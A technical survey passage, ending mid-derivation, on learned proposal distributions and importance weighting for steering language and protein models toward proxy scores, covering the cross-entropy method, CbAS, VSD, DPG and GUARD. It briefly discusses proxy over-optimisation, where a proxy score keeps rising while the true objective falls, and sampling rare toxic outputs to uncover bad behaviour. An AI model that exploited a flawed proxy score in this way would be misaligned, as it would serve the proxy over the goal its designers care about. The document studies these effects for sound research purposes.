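# Learned proposal distributions for steering generative models toward proxy scores

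## Targets, proposals and three kinds of error

Generative models produce text, images or protein sequences by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. Users often want only a particular kind of output, such as a protein that fluoresces more brightly, a more helpful reply or, when testing for faults, the rare reply that is abusive. Steering means shifting the model's draws toward the wanted kind. One method is to train a second model, the proposal, to produce such outputs often, and then weight each of its draws to correct for the difference between the proposal's distribution and the intended one.

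In a small example from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), the base model, p0, is a little language model that continues the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". A separate network, a toxicity classifier, scores each finished story. This is the proxy score, r, with the sign set here so that a high r marks a wanted output (in this case a toxic one, since the aim is to uncover rare bad behaviour). The true objective is whatever the designers care about, presumably whether a sensible reader would find the story toxic, and the classifier only approximates it. Other papers call the base model the prior or the reference model, and the proxy score the reward model or the oracle.

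Designers use proxies because the true objective is slow, costly or impossible to measure. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) describes protein design in which a regression model stands in for laboratory measurements. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true objective over some range of behaviour they have in mind. Their traffic example uses average vehicle speed in place of total commute time, which works well enough while people drive normally. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true one over the situations that a base policy visits, which leaves the proxy almost unconstrained elsewhere.

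### Two targets

A target distribution is the distribution one would like to sample. The tilted target multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score and rescales so that the total is one:

p_β(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs x.

β sets the strength of the steering. When one output scores a point higher than another, steering multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 if β is 1, by 7.4 if β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Zhao and colleagues instead write exp(βr), so in their paper a larger β means stronger steering.

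The tilted target also solves an optimisation problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) from q to p, written KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over draws x from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. A common method for fine-tuning language models looks for the distribution q that maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the base model, E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖p0). Taking logarithms in the definition of p_β gives r(x) = β·log(p_β(x)/p0(x)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(q‖p_β). The first term does not depend on q, so the objective is maximised when q equals the tilted target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out this equivalence for language models, and *Agentic Monte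 Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for the whole sequence of states that an agent passes through. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and importance sampling toward p_β therefore have the same target distribution, and any flaw in r carries over to that target.

The threshold target is simpler. It keeps the outputs whose score reaches some level η, discards the rest, and rescales:

p_η(x) = p0(x) / p if r(x) ≥ η, and 0 otherwise, where p is the base model's probability of passing.

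A threshold target keeps the base model's relative odds among the outputs that pass, whether they pass narrowly or by a wide margin. A tilted target excludes no output outright and gives more weight to higher scores without limit. Brookes and colleagues use one intermediate form, in which an oracle returns a range of likely values for each protein and each sequence is weighted in proportion to the probability that it meets the requirement.

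Best-of-n, the usual point of comparison, needs no training. It draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, but it samples neither target exactly. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) work through a toy case in which the base model returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score equals the output. Best-of-4 returns 1 about 94 percent of the time, whereas the tilted target with β = 1 would return it 73 percent of the time and a threshold target at 1 would always return it. Earlier papers commonly gave the KL divergence from best-of-n to the base model as log n − (n−1)/n. That expression grows without limit as n increases, while the true divergence in the toy case never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression is only an upper bound, though a fairly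 tight one when the base model seldom produces the same output twice in n draws.

### Importance sampling with numbers

Suppose outputs from the base model pass a threshold with probability 0.001, but nobody knows this figure. The direct way to estimate it is to draw 1,000 outputs and count the ones that pass, called hits. The expected number of hits is one, but about 37 percent of the time there will be none, leaving neither an estimate nor an example to examine.

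Now suppose a proposal q makes every passing output 500 times more probable than the base model does, so that half of its outputs pass the threshold. A thousand draws give about 500 hits. Counting each hit as one would put the base model's probability of passing at 0.5, which is far too high. Each hit is therefore counted with an importance weight, the ratio p0(x)/q(x), which here is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each miss counts as zero.

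| 1,000 draws from | Expected hits | Weight of a hit | Average weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | ±0.001 |
| proposal | 500 | 0.002 | 0.001 | ±0.00003 |

Both rows aim at the same answer. The second gets there with an error some thirty times smaller, and it leaves 500 examples behind.

In general, the weight is the unnormalised target divided by the proposal, which for the tilted target is w(x) = p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/q(x). The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant Z as long as the proposal can produce every output the target can. All hits in the example have the same weight, but in practice a learned proposal will favour some passing outputs over others, and those it rarely draws will have large weights when they appear.

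### Self-normalised weights and effective sample size

The goal is usually to obtain outputs that behave like draws from the target, or to estimate an average over it. Z is unknown, but neither task requires its value, because self-normalisation removes it. Each weight is divided by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to one. The normalised weights are then used either to compute a weighted average or as the probabilities for picking a single draw. As Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, this introduces some bias into the estimates when there are few draws. If the proposal equalled the target, all the weights would be identical and no correction would be needed.

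Unequal weights waste draws. The effective sample size measures this waste and equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 500 of 1,000 draws are hits with equal weights and the rest have weight zero, the effective sample size is 500. If one of ten draws has weight 91 and the other nine have weight 1 each, it is about 1.2, so for most purposes the sampler has produced a single output.

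The measure is convenient but much less reliable than its popularity suggests. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, find so many assumptions and approximations in its derivation that they doubt it is even a reasonable approximation of the quantity it is meant to estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that the formula does not take into account which average is being computed, and finds it highly unreliable for ordinary importance sampling when the weights have heavy tails, meaning that a few very large weights make up much of the total.

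Suppose the target splits its probability evenly between two kinds of output, A and B, and the proposal reproduces A faithfully but gives B a probability of one in a million. In 1,000 draws, B will almost certainly not appear. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, even though half of the target is missing. Because the effective sample size is calculated only from the draws that occurred, a high value is weak evidence that the proposal covers the target, though a low value is good evidence of a problem.

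### How many draws it takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the standard answer to how many draws are enough. Roughly exp(L) draws are necessary and sufficient, where L is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, KL(target‖q). This holds when the logarithm of the weight, for outputs drawn from the target, stays close to its average, as it often does. With n = exp(L + t) draws, their theorem gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks as t grows. With n = exp(L − t), it shows that the estimate of a quantity whose true value is 1 will probably fall well short. They prove a corresponding result for self-normalised weights.

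In the threshold example, the divergence from the threshold target to the base model is log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, so the rule gives exp(6.9), or about 1,000 base draws, as common sense would suggest for an event with probability 0.001. The divergence to the proposal is log 2, so the rule gives 2 draws from the proposal. These figures are orders of magnitude, and a usable estimate takes some multiple of them. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the rule into an exact condition, that n must be large compared with the weight (scaled to average one) of a typical draw from the target. For plain sampling of an event with probability p, this means that n times p must grow without limit.

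The A-and-B example shows why the sharpening matters. Its exp(L) is about 500, but half of the target consists of outputs with a scaled weight of 500,000, so reliable estimates need well over 500,000 draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule requires the logarithms of the weights to lie near their average, and here they fall in two distant clumps. When a proposal has dropped a whole category of outputs, its KL divergence alone can greatly understate the number of draws needed.

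Longer outputs require more samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through the case of coin flips, a crude stand-in for words. If the proposal flips a fair coin and the target flips one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the divergence is only 0.02 per flip. Over 100 flips, exp(L) is about 7. Over 1,000 flips, it is about 560 million, give or take a factor of several hundred. So even a target that differs only slightly from the base model at each step can require too many samples when outputs are long.

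Learning a proposal is useful because the desired outputs are often rare under the base model. Brookes and colleagues remark that the desired set in an interesting design problem is almost always exceedingly rare, since otherwise the problem would be easy, and that sampling from the base model would therefore take an arbitrarily large number of draws. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses the same difficulty in estimating how often random inputs trigger a given behaviour, and also uses a distribution that draws the relevant inputs more often. In the toxic-story experiment, with the threshold set above 99 percent classifier confidence, exact sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of draws. A learned proposal came close to exact sampling with orders of magnitude fewer draws.

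The sample-size rule also implies a training objective, which is to find the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the target among those the network can represent. The cross-entropy method, an older technique from rare-event simulation, uses this objective. Beh and colleagues show that the proposal's probability of a hit is at least exp(−L), where L is the divergence from the threshold target, so a proposal with an L of 2 must hit at least 13 percent of the time. However, training toward the target seems to require examples from it, which were hard to get in the first place.

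### Three kinds of error

Sampling error is the gap between the target distribution and the one a procedure samples from. It comes from drawing too few outputs and from proposals that give too little probability to part of the target, as with category B above. With enough draws, importance weights remove this error.

Look-ahead error arises because the classifier scores finished stories, but a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, also pass through unfinished stages. To steer from the first sentence, a procedure has to estimate from an unfinished story how the finished one will score. For a threshold target, the right quantity is the chance that the base model's continuation will pass, and a learned estimate of it is called a twist function. Suppose that one continuation in 100 passes after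 a certain opening, but the twist function estimates the chance as one in two. The sampler will then pick that opening 50 times too often. Most of its continuations fail and receive weight zero. The few that pass carry weights 50 times smaller than they would under a correct twist function, which cancels the excess, because the final weight divides by the earlier estimate and multiplies by the score of the full story. Zhao and colleagues rely on this property in their 2024 paper. The estimate of Z stays unbiased however poor the twist functions are, provided that the last weight uses the complete output.

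Cancelling the error takes extra draws, and it works less well when the twist function underestimates an opening. If the function gives almost no chance to an opening that would have succeeded, the sampler rarely starts there, and the correction can't take effect until a draw with that opening happens to survive. Look-ahead error that goes uncorrected in this way becomes sampling error.

Score error is the gap between the proxy score and the true objective. In the earlier example, the classifier flags stories with a total base probability of 0.001. Suppose human readers would call only 40 percent of those stories toxic, and would also object to some stories the classifier misses, which have a total probability of 0.0002. The true rate is then 0.0006, but importance sampling will estimate 0.001, and a million more draws will only make that estimate more precise. About 300 of the 500 hits are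 false alarms that get full weight, and the stories the classifier misses get zero weight however often the proposal produces them. Score error doesn't change the effective sample size, which is still 500.

The weight p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/q(x) depends on the base model, the proxy and the proposal, but not on the true objective. It can therefore correct sampling error and look-ahead error, but not score error. How large the score error becomes once the sampler has moved away from the base model is an open question. Laidlaw and colleagues find cases in which the proxy correlates with the true objective under the base policy, but the correlation breaks down when a system optimises the proxy. In the extreme case, called over-optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

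The factor p0 gives some indirect protection against errors in the score, because it reduces the weight of outputs that are implausible under the base model, and a score is often least reliable on those. In an example from Brookes and colleagues, the oracle's training data covered only half of the domain, and the most probable point of the conditioned distribution had a higher true value than the point with the highest oracle score. The factor does not protect against scoring errors on ordinary-looking outputs, because these are as plausible under the base model as any others.

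## Learning a proposal in rounds by weighted maximum likelihood

The oldest family of methods for learning a proposal works in rounds to overcome the shortage of target examples. Each round draws a batch of outputs from the current proposal, weights them by score and refits the generative model to the weighted batch. The refitted model becomes the next proposal, and the score threshold rises between rounds until it reaches the designer's intended level.

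The refitting step is weighted maximum likelihood. A generative model normally learns by maximising the sum of log q(x) over its training examples. Here the sum is of w(x)·log q(x), so an output with weight 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the training set, and one with weight 0 is ignored. The methods in this family share this step and differ mainly in the weight. The most important difference for errors in the score is whether the weight includes the ratio p0(x)/q(x). The original method for rare events included it, several later methods based on it omitted the ratio, and Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling (CbAS) restored it.

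### The cross-entropy method

In 1997, Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events in random networks. Two years later he modified it to use the KL divergence, also known as cross-entropy, and found that the new version could also solve optimisation problems. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) illustrates both uses with toy problems.

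The rare-event problem concerns a network of five links between points A and B. Each link has a random length from an exponential distribution, and the average lengths are 0.25, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. How often is the shortest route from A to B longer than 2? The base model p0 is the set of five distributions, the score is the length of the shortest route, and the proposal is a model of the same kind with different averages. One round goes as follows:

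1. Draw 1,000 networks from the current proposal (in the first round, from the base model).
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth of them reach.
3. Give each network at or above the threshold the weight p0(x)/q(x), and every other network zero.
4. Set each link's new average to its weighted mean length. For exponential distributions this is the exact weighted maximum-likelihood fit.

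The thresholds in the first four rounds were 0.575, 1.032, 1.502 and 1.917, and the fifth round reached 2. By then the averages for the first two links had risen to about 1.7 and 1.9, while the third had risen only from 0.1 to 0.13, evidently because stretching that link does little to lengthen the shortest route. A final 100,000 draws from the proposal, again weighted by p0(x)/q(x), gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3 percent. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same precision.

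Starting with a threshold of 2 would almost always have given every draw zero weight and left nothing to refit, because a thousand draws from the base model contain on average 0.013 networks with a route that long. Keeping the top tenth of draws makes such networks roughly ten times more common each round, provided that the refitted proposal resembles the draws that were kept. Raising a probability of 1.34 in 100,000 to one requires slightly fewer than five tenfold increases, which agrees with the five rounds it took.

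The optimisation problem is to recover ten hidden bits, and the score is the number of bits a guess gets right. The proposal holds one probability per bit, all starting at one half. Each round draws 50 guesses, keeps roughly the best five, and sets each bit's probability to the share of those guesses that have a one in that position. Three rounds were enough to find the answer. The procedure is almost identical to the one for rare events, but it omits the ratio. De Boer and colleagues explain that the starting probabilities were arbitrary, so correcting back to them would be meaningless.

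Dropping the ratio is risky even here. After the first round, four of the ten probabilities were already exactly 0 or 1, so those bits could no longer change. All four happened to be right, but if the surviving guesses had shared a wrong bit by chance, no later round could have corrected it.

In both toy problems the score is exact. The user cares about route length or the number of matching bits itself, so the only errors are sampling errors. The argument for leaving out the ratio is much weaker in protein design or text generation, where the score is a proxy and the base model contains information about which outputs are plausible or familiar.

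### Methods without the ratio

Reward-weighted regression applies the loop to reinforcement learning, where the refitted model is a policy, a distribution over actions given the current situation. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) used it to train simulated robot arms to follow a path. The arm tries motor commands from its current policy, each command gets a weight that depends on its reward, and a weighted regression on those commands gives the next policy. An arm with three degrees of freedom needed about two hours of real-time training to trace a figure of eight accurately. Weights must be positive, so practitioners often pass the reward through an exponential. In the present notation this gives w(x) = exp(r(x)/β), which contains neither p0 nor q.

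Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, showed that when rewards are positive and the policy can take any form, one round multiplies each action's probability by its expected return and divides it by the policy's average return. With two equally likely actions that return 3 and 1, the average is 2, so the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 and the average rises to 2.5. The average return never falls from one round to the next, and in the limit all the probability is on the best actions.

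The proof assumes exact updates, with no function approximation, so its guarantee does not extend to a neural network refitted to a few hundred draws. "Best" also means best by the reward the algorithm receives, so if that reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees convergence to the proxy's maximum.

Štrupl and colleagues also show that an increasing transformation of the reward can change the optimal policy, correcting Peters and Schaal's claim that a suitable one leaves it unchanged. Suppose one action always returns 2 and another returns 0 or 3 with equal chance. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. After exponentiation, the averages are about 7.4 and 10.5, so the second action now ranks higher, because exponential weights favour actions with variable rewards.

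*Design by adaptive sampling* (DbAS; Brookes and Listgarten, 2018) applies the loop to biological sequences. It weights each sequence x by P(S∣x), the probability under the oracle that x has the desired property S, such as a high yield of protein from a stretch of DNA. If S means "at least γ" and the oracle predicts a normal distribution for each sequence, a sequence with a predicted mean of exactly γ gets a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.16 if the mean is one standard deviation below γ and 0.98 if it is two above. Sequences predicted to fall slightly short of γ therefore still contribute to the refit. When the oracle's predictions have no uncertainty, the weights are all 0 or 1, as in the cross-entropy method.

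The oracle's predicted variance therefore matters a good deal. In one experiment, Brookes and Listgarten sought sequences with a particular expression level, rather than the highest. The designs scattered widely around that level, but clustered more tightly when the researchers artificially cut the oracle's variance from 0.36 to 0.05. This change added no information about the sequences, so an overconfident oracle would sharpen the weights in the same way.

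Each DbAS round fits the new model to the previous proposal conditioned on S. The base model is only the starting point, so the proposal can move further from it with each round. Brookes and Listgarten presented this freedom as an advantage, arguing that rival methods explore too little because they stay close to an initial training set. They tested this on DNA sequences of 6 to 13 letters, with randomly generated neural networks as oracles. There are at most 67 million sequences of any given length, so every one could be scored to find the true maximum. All methods started from 1,000 sequences, none above the 40th percentile, and could draw 10,000 more. DbAS nearly always found the best sequence, while the three rivals that stay near their initial data struggled to beat random search.

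In that experiment the oracle was also the ground truth. The same was true of a second experiment, where a model fitted to protein-expression data supplied both the score and the final evaluation. Brookes and Listgarten state that they assume an unbiased oracle, one whose predictions are correct on average. Their results are good evidence that DbAS raises a score efficiently, but they can't show what happens when the score is wrong.

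### Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling

A year later Brookes and Listgarten, now with Hahnbeom Park, dropped the assumption of an unbiased oracle. CbAS fixes the target before the first round, as the base model conditioned on the desired property:

p_S(x) = p0(x) · P(S∣x) / P(S), where P(S) is the base model's overall probability of S.

The aim is to find the search model q_φ, a generative model with parameters φ, that minimises KL(p_S‖q_φ). By the definition of the divergence,

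KL(p_S‖q_φ) = E_{p_S}[log p_S(x)] − E_{p_S}[log q_φ(x)].

The first term does not involve φ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second average, E_{p_S}[log q_φ(x)]. That would be ordinary maximum likelihood if one had draws from the target. One has draws from the base model instead, and substituting the definition of p_S turns the average over the target into an average over the base model:

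E_{p_S}[log q_φ(x)] = E_{p0}[P(S∣x) · log q_φ(x)] / P(S).

The constant P(S) has no effect on the best φ and drops out. Because the property is so rare under the base model, the last step draws from the current proposal q_t instead and corrects with an importance weight:

E_{p0}[P(S∣x) · log q_φ(x)] = E_{q_t}[ (p0(x)/q_t(x)) · P(S∣x) · log q_φ(x) ].

Replacing the average with a sum over a batch of draws gives weighted maximum likelihood with the weight w(x) = (p0(x)/q_t(x)) · P(S∣x).

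The factor P(S∣x) gives more weight to sequences that probably have the property, according to the oracle. The ratio p0(x)/q_t(x) corrects for how often the proposal samples each sequence. A sequence's average influence on the refit is therefore q_t(x) · (p0(x)/q_t(x)) · P(S∣x) = p0(x) · P(S∣x), which does not depend on the proposal. In every round, the refit targets the base model conditioned on the current threshold.

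| Method | Weight of a draw x | Base model in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, rare events | p0(x)/q(x) if r(x) ≥ γ, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Cross-entropy method, optimisation | 1 if r(x) ≥ γ, otherwise 0 | no |
| Reward-weighted regression | exp(r(x)/β) | no |
| Design by Adaptive Sampling | P(S∣x) | no |
| Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling | P(S∣x) · p0(x)/q(x) | yes |

The threshold γ rises over several rounds, so the proposal learns easier versions of the target property first. In each round, γ is set to a chosen percentile Q of the oracle's predictions for the current batch, and it never has to decrease. The steps must be small because of the sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis. If the proposal already matches the last round's target and a tenth of its draws pass the new threshold, some multiple of 10 draws is enough, but jumping directly to a one-in-a-million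 property would need some multiple of a million. Brookes and colleagues use batches of 100.

Small steps also keep the ratio p0(x)/q_t(x) manageable. If q_t moves far from p0, a few sequences get very large ratios and dominate the refit. Brookes and colleagues argue that the weighting prevents this because it pulls the proposal back toward the base model at each refit. That is plausible, but it holds only to the extent that a batch of 100 sequences represents the target, and reweighting can't restore a kind of sequence that the proposal has stopped producing.

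Brookes and colleagues use variational autoencoders, which draw a hidden vector z at random and decode it into a sequence x. The probability of a sequence is then a sum over every z that could have produced it, which is usually too large to compute. They therefore replace the ratio p0(x)/q_t(x) with the joint ratio p0(x,z)/q_t(x,z), using the z that produced each draw. This leaves the average exactly right, but the joint ratios vary at least as much as the ratios they replace, so some effective sample size is lost.

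### Two tests with an unreliable score

The first experiment is the earlier example in which the oracle was trained on only half of the domain. The true objective is a two-bump function of a single number x, and the oracle is a neural network trained on noisy observations of it. For comparison, Brookes and colleagues trained a second network on the whole domain. The oracle's prediction keeps rising where the true function drops quickly to zero. Each network also has the same uncertainty at every x, so P(S∣x) is high in that region even though the prediction is wrong, and only the factor p0 limits the search there.

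Brookes and colleagues ran CbAS for 50 rounds of 100 draws, with a bell curve as the search model. Because the example was one-dimensional, they could also compute the target by numerical integration and compare the result with it. The search ended close to the target with both networks. With the half-trained network, the target peaked near a local maximum of the true curve and gave little probability to the region where the network was badly wrong. They say the example is meant to aid intuition and concede that in other settings a prior could misdirect the search.

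The second experiment uses green fluorescent protein. Testing the proposed proteins in the lab would have meant making and measuring each one, so Brookes and colleagues simulated their brightness instead. They fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, to a published set of fluorescence measurements and treated its predictions as the actual brightness of any sequence. They then picked 5,000 sequences at random from the dimmest fifth of the data and used them to train both the oracles and the base model. The oracles were a single neural network, an ensemble of five and an ensemble of twenty. The task was to find bright proteins with an oracle trained only on dim ones. All three oracles, even the ensemble of twenty, were severely biased on the 27,404 brighter sequences left out of training.

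The experiments compared CbAS with seven other methods. DbAS, reward-weighted regression and a version of the cross-entropy method use weighted refits without the base model. A variant of Feedback GAN also retrains a generator on high-scoring samples, but it replaces its old samples only gradually, which keeps it loosely tied to the initial data. The other three methods use gradients to increase the score. Each method ran three times per oracle, with a budget of 10,000 samples or gradient steps per run.

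Oracle scores rose for the three methods without the base model, but the simulated brightness of the same sequences did not rise with them. CbAS reached the highest simulated brightness, and its samples with higher oracle scores were also brighter. This matters in practice because a designer who doesn't know the true brightness will pick the sequence with the highest oracle score.

The comparison between CbAS and DbAS is the most informative. Their weights differ only in the ratio p0(x)/q(x), so it is fairly direct evidence that the ratio caused the difference in results. The comparison with reward-weighted regression is less fair. Brookes and colleagues chose its steepness, equivalent to β = 0.02, by searching for the value that most increased the oracle's score. When the oracle is biased, this amounts to tuning the method to exploit the bias.

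The experiment provides limited evidence because the ground truth was a smooth statistical model, each condition had only three runs, and no proteins were synthesized. The set-up also suited CbAS, because the oracles and the base model learned from the same 5,000 sequences, so p0 indicated where the oracles had seen data. Brookes and colleagues distinguish this reading of p0 from another, in which it describes realistic inputs, such as proteins that fold. A base model trained on a broad collection of natural proteins would fit the second reading. It would steer the search away from sequences that don't fold, but it could give high probability to many proteins on which the oracle is unreliable.

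The 2018 and 2019 papers give opposite advice about the base model, each supported by tests under conditions that favour it. Staying near the initial data only slows the search when the score is exact, but leaving that data is the main danger when the score fails away from its training data. According to the 2019 paper, DbAS should suffice when the oracle is certain to be unbiased. Designers seldom have that certainty, so the ratio seems the safer default.

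### Later sequence-design work

Neither DbAS nor CbAS takes new measurements during the search. Later researchers have often used both in a setting where a laboratory measures each batch and the score model learns from the results before the next round. *Variational Search Distributions* (Steinberg, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for that setting, VSD, and compares it with its predecessors.

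VSD has the same target as CbAS in each round but measures the divergence in the other direction. It minimises KL(q‖p_S), which is equivalent to maximising

E_q[log P(S∣x)] − KL(q‖p0).

This is the KL-penalised objective from language-model fine-tuning, with log P(S∣x) as the score and β equal to 1. If the search model can represent p_S exactly, minimising the KL divergence in either direction gives p_S. Otherwise, the two directions give different results. If the target is split evenly between outputs A and B, as in the earlier example, and the proposal produces only A, the CbAS divergence, KL(p_S‖q), is infinite, while the VSD divergence, KL(q‖p_S), is log 2, or about 0.7. A search model trained by VSD can therefore miss part of the target and incur only a small penalty. That may be harmless for someone who wants a batch of good sequences, but it's more serious in importance sampling, where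 the proposal has to cover the whole target.

In exchange, VSD trains more steadily. CbAS draws a fixed batch from the old proposal, while VSD draws fresh samples from the current model throughout training and weights each one's contribution to the gradient by log P(S∣x) + log p0(x) − log q(x). This is the logarithm of the CbAS weight, computed with the current model in place of the old one. If one sequence's CbAS weight is 1,000 times another's, it almost entirely outweighs the other in the refit, whereas their VSD weights differ by only 6.9. Steinberg and colleagues also credit the fresh sampling for VSD's better use of complex generative models.

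The first comparison scores sequences using experimental measurements rather than a simulator. It uses three datasets, two of enzyme variants and one of short DNA sequences, in which experimenters had measured nearly every possible sequence. Over ten rounds of 128 sequences each, VSD performed best on most measures, including the number of distinct sequences found above the threshold. CbAS and DbAS used the same kind of score model as VSD wherever possible.

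These results support VSD as a way of fitting the search model, but they are a weak test of the base model's protective role, because Steinberg and colleagues used a uniform base model in these experiments. The factor p0(x) was therefore the same for every sequence and could not distinguish familiar sequences from unfamiliar ones. One of their results is still relevant to anchoring. When they tested a method that maximises the expected log-probability of success without a KL term, its search model collapsed onto a single sequence and performed badly throughout. Even a uniform base model prevents this collapse, because the KL term then rewards spreading probability across sequences.

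For longer proteins, including green fluorescent protein, nobody can measure every sequence, so Steinberg and colleagues went back to treating neural network predictions as the true scores. VSD was again among the leading methods. They warn that some of these networks predict poorly outside their training data, which limits what the results imply for real proteins. In some runs the best design could score above the best protein in the experimental data, which was possible because a network assigned the scores. On artificial functions defined by exact formulas, VSD beat CbAS and was competitive with LaMBO-2, a method that guides a diffusion model.

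*Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets* (2025) builds on the same loop. In each round, the method fits a classifier that estimates whether a sequence belongs to a desired set, such as the designs better than the best so far. It then updates the generator with the VSD objective, including the penalty for departing from the base model.

Steinberg and colleagues also prove a convergence result that CbAS lacks. Under technical assumptions, including that the true objective behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, VSD's target distribution approaches the true threshold target, and the divergence between them shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements. The proof depends on new measurements in every round, which reduce the error in the score. With a fixed oracle, more rounds can only bring the search model closer to p0(x)·P(S∣x) and don't correct any errors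 in P(S∣x).

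## Learning proposals for language models

The weighted refits used in protein design also work for text with little change. The proposal q usually starts as a copy of the base model, and each sample is a complete reply or story. An added difficulty is that a language model generates its opening words long before a classifier can score the result. The training objective also matters more, since many quite different texts can satisfy the same request and a proposal can easily learn to produce only one kind.

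### Mode-seeking and mass-covering training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the common way to fine-tune a language model on a reward, minimises KL(q‖p), where q is the proposal and p is the tilted target. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples outputs from the current q and makes an output more likely when its score, minus the penalty for departing from the base model, is above average. Outputs that q never produces add nothing to KL(q‖p), and PPO can't learn from them. The proposal can therefore settle on one high-probability region of the target, or mode, and stay there, which is why researchers call this training mode-seeking.

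Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(p‖q), the same divergence as CbAS. It draws from q and follows the gradient

E_q[ w(x) · ∇log q(x) ], with w(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / q(x).

This is the CbAS refit done in small steps, with fresh draws at each one. If the target often produces an output that q almost never produces, the divergence is large, and the output gets a huge weight on the rare occasions when q draws it. Training therefore pushes q to cover the whole target, so this direction is called mass-covering.

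To illustrate the effect on importance weights, suppose the target gives 49.95 percent of its probability to outputs of kind A, the same to kind B, and 0.1 percent to everything else. The network can't represent this target exactly, and training can produce either of two proposals.

| | Narrow proposal | Wide proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws: A / B / other | 99.8% / 0.1% / 0.1% | 10% / 10% / 80% |
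| KL(q‖p), mode-seeking | 0.68 | 5.03 |
| KL(p‖q), mass-covering | 2.76 | 1.60 |
| Share of B after weighting 100 draws | 0 in nine runs out of ten, otherwise about 91% or more | about 50%, give or take 11 points |

The narrow proposal scores higher on PPO's objective, and the wide one scores higher on DPG's. For a user who takes single replies and never reweights them, the narrow proposal is better, because nearly all its draws are good, compared with one in five of the wide proposal's. For a user who reweights, the wide proposal is better. The weights shrink its useless draws to almost nothing, leaving about 20 useful ones out of 100. With the narrow proposal, 100 draws usually contain no B at all, and reweighting can't make up for that. If a single B does appear, its weight is about 1,000 times that of an A, so it dominates the weighted sample. The effective sample size in a typical run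 is about 100 for the narrow proposal and 20 for the wide one, so it wrongly suggests that the narrow proposal is better for reweighting.

The narrow proposal can produce everything the target can, so it meets the formal condition that *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states for text. But by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the number of draws required depends on KL(p‖q), the divergence that mass-covering training reduces.

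A designer choosing a target distribution does not always want it to cover everything. Chan and colleagues combine several language models into one distribution and derive a different combination from each direction of the divergence. One direction gives the product of the models' probabilities, which favours texts that are likely under all of them. The other gives the average, which keeps any text that is likely under at least one. The product consistently did better in their experiments. Once the target is fixed, however, a proposal that has to be reweighted toward it should still cover all of it.

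### A learned proposal followed by rejection sampling

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) applies DPG to requests with a strict pass-or-fail test, such as whether the text contains a given string. Its method, GUARD, trains a proposal toward the threshold target, then draws from the proposal until a text passes and returns that text.

The rejection step is necessary because a language model's final layer never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. Fine-tuning can make a forbidden text very unlikely, but can't exclude it. Deleting forbidden words during generation does exclude it, but distorts the distribution. Suppose a base model continues "Once upon a time, there was a" with "dragon" or "kitten" equally often, and the rule forbids the word "blood", which would appear in nine in ten dragon stories and no kitten stories. Of the stories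 that pass, 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent, are about dragons. If the sampler instead deletes "blood" from the possible next words, every story passes, but half are still about dragons.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a single language model cannot always match the target exactly, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. In their proof, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and the test checks the guess. A model that matched the target exactly would give a puzzle non-zero probability only if it had a solution, so the model's next-token probabilities would provide a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. The theorem covers exact matching in the worst case and doesn't rule out a close approximation for ordinary requests, which the method relies on.

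How good the approximation is determines both the speed of rejection sampling and the distribution of what it returns. Let a be the fraction of proposals that pass and q′ the distribution of those that do. On passing texts q(x) = a·q′(x), and substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q′) − log a.

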